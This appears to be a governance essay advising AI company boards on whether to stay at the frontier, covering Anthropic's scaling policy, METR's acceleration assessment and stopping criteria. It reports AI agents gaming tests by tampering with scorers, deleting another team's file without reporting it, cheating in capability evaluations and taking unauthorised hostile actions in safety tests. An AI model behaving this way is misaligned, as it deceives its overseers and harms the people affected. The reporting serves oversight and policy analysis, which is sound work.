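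The evidence on outside testing is weaker. METR's predecessor tested both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, so neither company clearly led. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026 looking for gaps in how it monitors its AI agents. They examined the system as it existed up to 21 July, and Amodei didn't propose embedded evaluators until September. His proposal may still have had an effect, since Amodei reports that a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. A board could check this by finding out which rivals host such evaluators a year from now, and which had planned to before September.

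The frameworks also influenced the law. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety frameworks, and for rules in New York and the European Union. This is plausible because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, about three weeks before the governor signed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had passed a stricter one the year before, which the governor vetoed. The governor then convened an expert panel, which supplied much of the new approach. Anthropic had asked for changes to the stricter bill and given the amended version only lukewarm support. Anthropic's example in adopting a framework probably did more for SB 53 than its endorsement, and an independent researcher could check this with Wiener's staff.

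A board that counts SB 53 as a benefit should also weigh Anthropic's draft federal bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft turned Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

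Influence can also weaken rivals' policies. In the February 2026 rewrite that dropped its commitment to pause, Anthropic also turned some of the stricter security standards into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This may have happened before. In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's policy widened a clause that let the company relax safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, and OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework the following April. The order of dates doesn't prove that OpenAI copied the clause. But Anthropic's supporters rely on the same kind of evidence when they argue that it influenced rivals' original frameworks, so a board has to apply the same standard to both claims.

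Williams and Freund became more positive about the rewrite. Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and it had added regular risk reports. It had also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. That promise is also a form of norm-shaping, in which Anthropic would follow a competitor's lead.

Amodei also suggests that recruits can influence rivals by telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He doesn't name any of the practices they mention, and writes that people underestimate such effects because they "often happen implicitly". That makes his account hard to check, but Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and could find out which practice each of them mentioned, to which company and when. An outside researcher could then compare those dates with the dates on which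 rivals changed. The comparison would have to include practices that recruits admired but no rival adopted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is probably one, since no other frontier developer has copied it.

### What happened when Anthropic stood aside

Displacement is easier to study when a company steps back, because researchers can see whether anyone takes its place. Anthropic stepped back twice in early 2026.

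Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply Claude to the US Defense Department, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced that it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

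A replacement was therefore available almost immediately, which is consistent with the displacement claim. It is much harder to tell whether the replacement was less careful. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said its agreement protected the same two limits, and it added firmer wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. The military's use of the models is secret, so outsiders can't compare what OpenAI permits with what Anthropic would have permitted.

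The dispute may be better evidence of norm-shaping. If OpenAI insisted on the two limits because Anthropic had just made them famous, Anthropic's refusal achieved something that signing would not have. But Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff during the dispute that the company shared those limits. Anthropic also refused despite having good reason to expect a replacement, which shows that it doesn't always act on the claim that someone else would do it anyway.

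The second case is Mythos. Anthropic's staff had an early version from February 2026, two months before the April announcement and four months before the public got Fable. In the meantime, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to find and fix weaknesses in important software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

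In hacking, at least, a rival matched Mythos within weeks of its announcement, and about two months after Anthropic's staff first had the model. That supports the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. It also means that holding Mythos back could keep such skills from the public only briefly, although a few weeks are useful if defenders spend them repairing software.

Two months is an upper estimate of Anthropic's lead in this field, because OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 for some time before the public did. CA23 estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use for safety, which is of the same order. And a company may not be able to use all the lead it has. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research*, a post on LessWrong, predicts a period in which researchers suspect that a training run might be dangerous but carry on because a worse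 group is still training. It adds that finding safe work for all the capabilities researchers is awkward. A board should ask how many weeks of lead the company has given up for safety, since that is better evidence than a plan to give up some later.

The Mythos delay also gives a rough idea of how restraint affects the business. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, the company withstood the losses. It held back its best model for about four months and still carried out a record stock market listing in November. Directors who hear that any delay would drop them from the frontier have a counterexample from their own company. But Anthropic kept using Mythos internally throughout, so the episode shows what can happen when a company delays a release and gives little evidence about slowing research.

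Sales figures are a poor substitute for cases like these. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three to four times. That gap doesn't establish displacement, because most of Anthropic's growth could be new demand. If OpenAI's revenue went from 10 to 35 in a year and Anthropic's from 1 to 10, Anthropic's share of their combined sales would rise from 9% to 22%, even though OpenAI's sales had more than tripled. Todd also points out that revenue pays for more computing power, which keeps the growth going. The same sale can therefore add to both displacement and acceleration, so a board has to count it both for and against staying at the frontier.

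### Whether Anthropic is the more careful developer

The two natural experiments indicate how quickly someone would replace Anthropic, but the displacement claim also depends on the replacement being worse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched on 1 December 2026, compares models on one measure, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent might cheat, for instance, by tampering with the program that scores it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

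| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of 20 places. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) from Nvidia and two Chinese developers were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

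The value of displacement on this measure depends almost entirely on whose customers Anthropic takes, because Claude cheats about a twelfth as often as Grok but more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference between the two leaders, Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra, may mean very little, though. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. One scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between the leaders, but far less than the whole difference between either of them and Grok.

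The table is not a reliable ranking of companies, because Google's two entries are further apart than Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's are from each other. A developer's care in training one model evidently doesn't guarantee the same result in another, perhaps cheaper, model.

Cheating on low-stakes tasks matters mainly if it predicts worse behaviour. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But models can rank differently on different tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model with the best cheating score, took unauthorised hostile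 actions more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, to see what the model would attempt. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

Even CA23 had written, two days before Gray Swan's launch, that Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved in everyday ways than OpenAI's. That may well be true on other measures, which is a reason for a board to choose its measures before it sees the scores.

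A cheating rate also leaves out most of what determines *c* and *d*, the chances of catastrophe if one company or another leads. It doesn't measure how well a developer protects its models from theft, what it lets unreleased models do inside the company, or whether it would stop if a test went badly. Directors can learn the first two about their own company from an outside audit. For rivals, they will mostly have to rely on published reports, so their estimate of *d* should span a wide range.

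### What Anthropic's speed costs

The best evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

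The published part of the case uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

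According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but data on unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. A director who follows only public releases will notice an acceleration late. Models also sometimes cheat on the tests used to build this sort of index, which makes it less reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Directors should ask whether anyone removed the runs that involved cheating before calculating the trend.

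METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, didn't cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both figures can be right. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

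A model improves through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, the contribution from better methods has to triple, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the discovery of better methods grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to around ten times as much. A board should therefore never use staff's own reports of their productivity to measure how fast the company is moving.

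METR's figure is still not the acceleration cost, *A*, because METR measured the company's own pace, not its effect on the field. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Rivals also speed up for reasons of their own. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures, relative to a trend starting in 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one in September 2024.

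As a rough calculation, if the whole field moves at 1.4 times its old pace, every year brings 4.8 extra months of progress. In the earlier illustration, the developer's presence could offset about 12 months in total. Anthropic would add that many months in two and a half years if it caused all of the field's acceleration, and in ten years if it caused a quarter. Nobody has published an estimate of its share. An outside researcher could look for one by checking whether rivals moved up launches, bought more computing power or copied methods after Anthropic's releases, compared with their earlier plans.

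The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. If that reason is sincere, Anthropic believes its knowledge would speed up its rivals, which is one of the ways a developer adds to *A*. Keeping the knowledge secret reduces this effect but also prevents outsiders from estimating it. Anthropic's directors, however, can ask to read the full version.

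Boards should also ask about a part of the assessment that Anthropic dropped midway. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but had not reached a conclusion when the check was dropped. The division matters because safety research is one of the benefits that are supposed to outweigh acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures on how it allocates computing power, and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

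An episode from August shows why directors need the underlying numbers. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's policy places its warning threshold for AI-driven progress at roughly two, so a director who had read only the public wording would have thought there was more time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed that threshold. Anthropic said in its amended registration statement of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models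 and its overall rate of progress.

### An evidence request for the board

A board could send management the request below before relying on the case for staying at the AI frontier. The board, not management, should choose the outside sources and receive their reports directly. The dates suit a board that starts in January 2027, and each item is due again before any vote that depends on it.

| Claim | Test, and what would count against the claim | Source independent of management | First review |
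|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming anyway | When did each rival's staff first have a model equal to ours? Against: gaps of six months or more | Evaluator with access to several developers | 31 March 2027 |
| Rivals adopt our safety practices | List every practice we promoted, with rivals' adoption dates and reasons. Against: they had planned it already, or moved only when governments set a deadline | Academic researcher who interviews rivals and legislators | 30 June 2027 |
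| We take customers from less careful developers | What would customers have bought otherwise? Against: mostly an equally careful rival's model, or nothing | Market research firm | 31 March 2027 |
| We are more careful | Compare all developers on measures the board chose in advance. Against: no clear advantage over the rival we would displace | Public testing body and security auditor | 31 March 2027 |
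| We will use our lead for safety | How many weeks of lead have we given up so far? Against: none, or only when it cost nothing | Evaluator with access to training schedules | Before the next large training run |
| Our safety research justifies frontier work | What share of computing power goes to safety, and which results do rivals use? Against: a falling share, or results that needed no frontier model | Evaluator with access to computing records | 31 March 2027 |
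| We need this much revenue | What position could we keep with half the proposed spending? Against: nearly the same one | Financial adviser with no fee tied to the deal | Before the next computing contract |
| We add little acceleration | How much faster is the field moving, and how did rivals respond to our releases? Against: rivals moved their plans forward | Evaluator whose full report goes to directors | 30 June 2027 |

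Reviews vary in how independent they are, so the board should ask for the terms of each review along with its findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's own report, so they couldn't have found anything it left out. METR took no payment for the later assessment and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

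Directors can spot some warning signs without technical knowledge. The most serious is evidence that management gathered only after the decision, as when Wyoming's lawyers found a better explanation for the coal leases on appeal. Directors can detect this by comparing the dates of the supporting papers with the date the company became committed, which may be months before the formal vote. They should be equally wary if management drops a test before the results arrive, or changes a measure soon after a rival does better on it.

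Staff surveys deserve particular suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions provided little evidence about the level of risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party conduct the surveys and interview employees instead.

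Forecasts that nobody checks against outcomes are another bad sign. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If outside experts can be this far off, a board should ask to see how management's past predictions about rivals turned out before it accepts another.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, asks Anthropic's employees to record in advance what evidence would make them leave. Directors can likewise ask management which answer in the table would change its recommendation on each proposal. If management treats a rival's fast progress as a reason to hurry to keep up, and its slow progress as a chance to extend the company's lead safely, evidence about the rival's pace has no bearing on the vote.

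## Writing the stopping criteria in advance

Anthropic has already tried to bind itself in advance. Its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The company promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

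Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the responsible ones lose the ability to do safety research. Here the company used the frontier-presence argument to remove a limit on its own conduct. The policy also acknowledges that such a situation "has not yet arisen". No rival had forced Anthropic to choose between its promise and its place at the frontier, but the company thought one probably would.

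Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it preferred to admit the problem.

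The old policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, because the policy required it to prepare for a level of capability that its models might have reached. So the promise worked when the safeguards were affordable, but nobody knows whether it would have worked for expensive ones, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before it required them.

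Some people felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected this and wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Williams and Freund agree that it could, but say that it gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

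Williams and Freund still think that dropping the promise openly was Anthropic's best option. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Keeping the promise but using an exception would have tempted it to argue that each increase in risk was small. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so triggered costly safeguards. But Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the world has lost a credible signal, because a pause would have shown governments that the company meant its warnings.

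A board that wants a stopping criterion to hold should make it slower to change, much as Odysseus ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied from the mast. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. The board could instead require six months' notice and the trust's consent, and keep the old rule for any model already in training.

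### What still binds Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic complies with California's law on safety frameworks through a separate document, so breaking the policy doesn't necessarily break the law.

Some of the policy's terms apply whatever rivals do. Anthropic must keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its present ones, and must publish regular risk reports. It also needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust if *marginal risk* plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger the company adds to what other developers create anyway. The approval requirement is the most useful term for a director, because management must bring the frontier-presence argument to the board whenever it relies on that argument.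 However, the policy doesn't specify who decides that marginal risk has played a "major role". If the company judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to get regulation.

The promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors and cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

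| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
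| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The last row is the situation the frontier-presence argument describes. Anthropic has said only, in a sentence added after version 3.0, that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

The promise to match careful rivals is also weaker than it looks. It applies only if there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safeguards, so one careless company would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

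### How competitor clauses loosen together

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first competitor clause, in its 2023 policy, was very narrow and let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The wider 2024 clause covered any rival without equivalent safeguards and added that Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Both versions set a high standard that the company could lower. Since February it has started from a lower standard, which it will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead.

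A clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than anything Anthropic has promised for the case of a close and careless rival. But OpenAI's clause only lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, while Anthropic's can also require Anthropic to raise them. Under a vaguer term in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

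Two companies with clauses like OpenAI's could both end up much less safe without either breaking its rules. Suppose each has safeguards that merit 9 out of 10, and each underrates the other by one point, an easy mistake because people know their own work best. The first company rates its rival at 8 and lowers its own safeguards to just above 8. The second then rates the first at about 7 and drops to just above 7. After one more move each, the first is at about 6 and the second at about 5, and each sincerely believes it is the more careful company. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because each company compares its next step with a world that the previous step made more dangerous.

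Boards can stop the slide by setting a minimum that doesn't depend on rivals, and by having an outsider compare the safeguards.

A clause that only requires developers to match competitors' stronger safeguards has a different weakness. If every developer adopted Anthropic's appendix, careful developers would have to stay careful, but if they all started with weak safeguards and none was clearly ahead, none would have to improve first. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to the standards it recommends for the industry. That is understandable for one company, but the clause would not strengthen weak safeguards until some company did commit alone.

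### What followed when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI-accelerated research several times. In February 2026, a model met it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

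Because progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the gain in a year. In the policy's example, ordinary progress makes the inputs to a model nine times as effective in a year. A company moving at double speed makes two years of progress in one, so its inputs become 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18 times.

Anthropic relied on the second route when it said in its November filing that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the successive versions of the filing. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. The day before the November determination, it published an assessment of its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold.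 Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate announcement.

The policy required ambitious research on security, full records of critical AI development with AI systems checking them for trouble, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better internal methods of finding ways past its safeguards, but it did not require the company to slow down. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already met one related goal on 6 October, almost three months early, when it completed an automated system for attacking its own biological and chemical filters. These measures are worthwhile, and some would help the company notice a problem, but none would give it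 more time to fix one. In the November filing, Anthropic added that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced two steps that do take time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also put off the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

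In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Anthropic's waits would then add up to 84 days, and the legally required waits Amodei proposes to between 12 and 18 months. The comparison seems fair, although Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step". Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that morning, according to Parekh. Directors should therefore be slower to assume that investors will punish any restraint, though one morning's trading can't show that a longer wait would be cheap.

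The policy required neither of the steps the company announced, and the company could freely withdraw either one. When a board adopts a threshold, it should therefore also decide what the company will stop doing when it reaches it.

### Criteria for danger and speed

The most familiar kind of criterion links a dangerous capability to a safeguard, as the 2023 policy did. It addresses the harm directly, and a board can take most of the list from existing frameworks. Management can get around it by reporting that the tests are inconclusive or by redefining the capability. The board can deal with inconclusive tests by settling beforehand who gets the benefit of the doubt. Williams and Freund also suggest making the board approve any release above a certain capability, which would cost little. A resolution could read:

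> If management cannot show that a model lacks a listed dangerous capability, the company will treat the model as having it. The company will not release the model, or use it for research on more capable models, until the board's safety committee has approved the matching safeguards in writing.

Capability tests don't measure the acceleration cost, so a board also needs a limit on speed. A single number is risky here. METR's calculation of 1.97 from the private August figures was just short of the threshold, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it, according to Zinner. Nothing about the danger changes between 1.97 and 2. Benchmark scores also arrive months after the research that produced them, so a board that waits for a confirmed figure will act late. It could use the top of an outside evaluator's range instead:

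> If the upper end of the evaluator's estimate shows the company improving its models twice as fast as it did in the agreed earlier period, the company will stop using its newest models for capabilities research until the directors have read the full report and voted to resume.

Anthropic would meet this condition on the day it adopted it, judging by METR's estimate of the company's speed in October. Management may therefore propose a higher figure, and directors should ask what makes that figure safe. The usual way around a speed limit is to change the baseline. In July, for instance, Anthropic decided not to count the threshold as crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown from other causes. There is a case for that change, because steady progress is less alarming than runaway progress. But it means the company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the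 threshold, so the board should fix the baseline when it sets the limit.

A different approach makes the company earn each advance in capability through progress on safety. Its merit is that the board needn't forecast anything about rivals. If the safety research goes well the company can move quickly, and if it stalls, so does the training. The way around it is to choose easy milestones, or to count papers and spending instead of solved problems. Someone outside the training team should therefore set each milestone, and should do so before anyone knows how hard it will be:

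> The company will not start training a model it expects to surpass its best existing one until an outside evaluator confirms that the company has met the safety milestone for that model. The safety committee will set the milestone before the previous model finishes training.

### Criteria for the argument's own premises

Some criteria test whether the reasons for staying at the frontier are still true. To test displacement, a board can compare the company's safety with a rival's, and it can keep this criterion even if it has no idea how large the absolute risks are. Management's easiest way around it is to pick a bad rival. On Gray Swan's cheating test, for example, the choice between Grok and OpenAI's best model would decide the result. The wording has to settle that choice:

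> If two reviews in a row show no clear safety advantage over the rival most likely to win our customers, the company will not train a model more capable than that rival's best, and management may not cite displacement to support any proposal.

If a rival has become equally careful, the company loses little of its mission by letting the rival go first, even though doing so may look like a punishment for other people's improvement. The company can keep selling models in the meantime.

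Norm-shaping needs a date, because its supporters can always say that the influence is still on its way. The criterion should name the practices and the companies. Otherwise management could count a trivial practice, or one that the rival had already planned:

> By 31 December 2027, at least two of the rivals listed in the schedule must have adopted at least one of the practices listed there, and an outside researcher must have found that the company's example contributed. If not, the company will give norm-shaping no weight in its decisions for the following year and will not try to take the lead in capability.

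A determined management could get around this one too, by listing practices that governments are about to require. The researcher should be able to remove those practices from the list.

### Automatic expiry, and a deadline that charity trustees kept

The criteria so far all depend on somebody noticing that a condition has been met and having the courage to point it out. Automatic expiry reverses this, because the activity ends unless the directors vote to continue:

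> The board's approval of frontier training expires on 31 December 2027. The directors may renew it for up to one year, on evidence gathered in the previous six months, if a majority of those with no financial stake in the company agree. No new contract for computing power may run past the expiry date without a right to cancel or resell.

Boards can make an approval's expiry date ineffective by renewing out of habit on last year's papers, or by signing contracts that make stopping unthinkable by the time the date arrives. A right to cancel those contracts would cost money, perhaps a lot, and suppliers might refuse it for part of the capacity, but the board would at least learn the price of being able to stop.

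Charity trustees have worked under a rule of this sort, with a fixed deadline. In July 2018 the Church of England's governing assembly, the General Synod, voted by 347 to 4 that the Church's investment bodies should sell their shares by 2023 in any fossil fuel company that was not prepared to align itself with the Paris climate agreement. Until then these bodies, which include the charity that manages the Church's endowment, would use their shares to press the companies to do so. They kept the shares because they thought they could do more good as owners than by leaving them to investors who cared less, which resembles the frontier-presence argument.

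The Synod built in several of the features an AI board would need. It set the deadline five years ahead, when nobody could know which companies would fail. The investors relied on assessments by the Transition Pathway Initiative, which uses research from the London School of Economics. They had helped found the initiative, so it wasn't wholly independent of them, but they didn't do the scoring. They also acted before the deadline. In 2021 the Church Commissioners, who manage the endowment, excluded 20 oil and gas companies. In June 2023 they concluded that none of the remaining large companies was aligned with the agreement and excluded 11 more, including BP, Shell and ExxonMobil. The Church's Pensions Board, which had helped lead investors' talks with Shell for years, also gave up its oil holdings.

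For an AI company, a similar rule would say that the board will try to improve the industry from the frontier until a given date, and will then drop back if an outside assessor finds that the attempt has failed. This rule would be much harder to keep, because the Church's investors could sell their oil shares in an afternoon and put the money elsewhere, whereas an AI company would be holding back its main business while its staff and stockholders objected. Because of the deadline, the Church's trustees did what they had said they would do, but the sales did little to change the oil companies. Shell weakened an emissions target in 2024, and in 2025 BP abandoned its plan to cut oil and gas production.

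### Whether rivals would slow down too

Anthropic based its February rewrite on the expectation that others would not hold back. By the end of autumn, that was harder to assume. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the response to Amodei's September call to slow down as a rare agreement between competitors, although other forces were still pushing for speed.

In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are strong enough to do so, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of acceleration does more harm than it used to, and a board that worked out its allowance a few years ago should recalculate it.

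OpenAI's behaviour has been mixed. In late September Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In October he took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every developer to agree on one.

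The most specific proposal came in November from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants common limits for the industry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki would measure capability partly by *pretraining loss*, the text-prediction measure that OpenAI has published, which is taken after a model's first and largest stage of training and is lower for better models.

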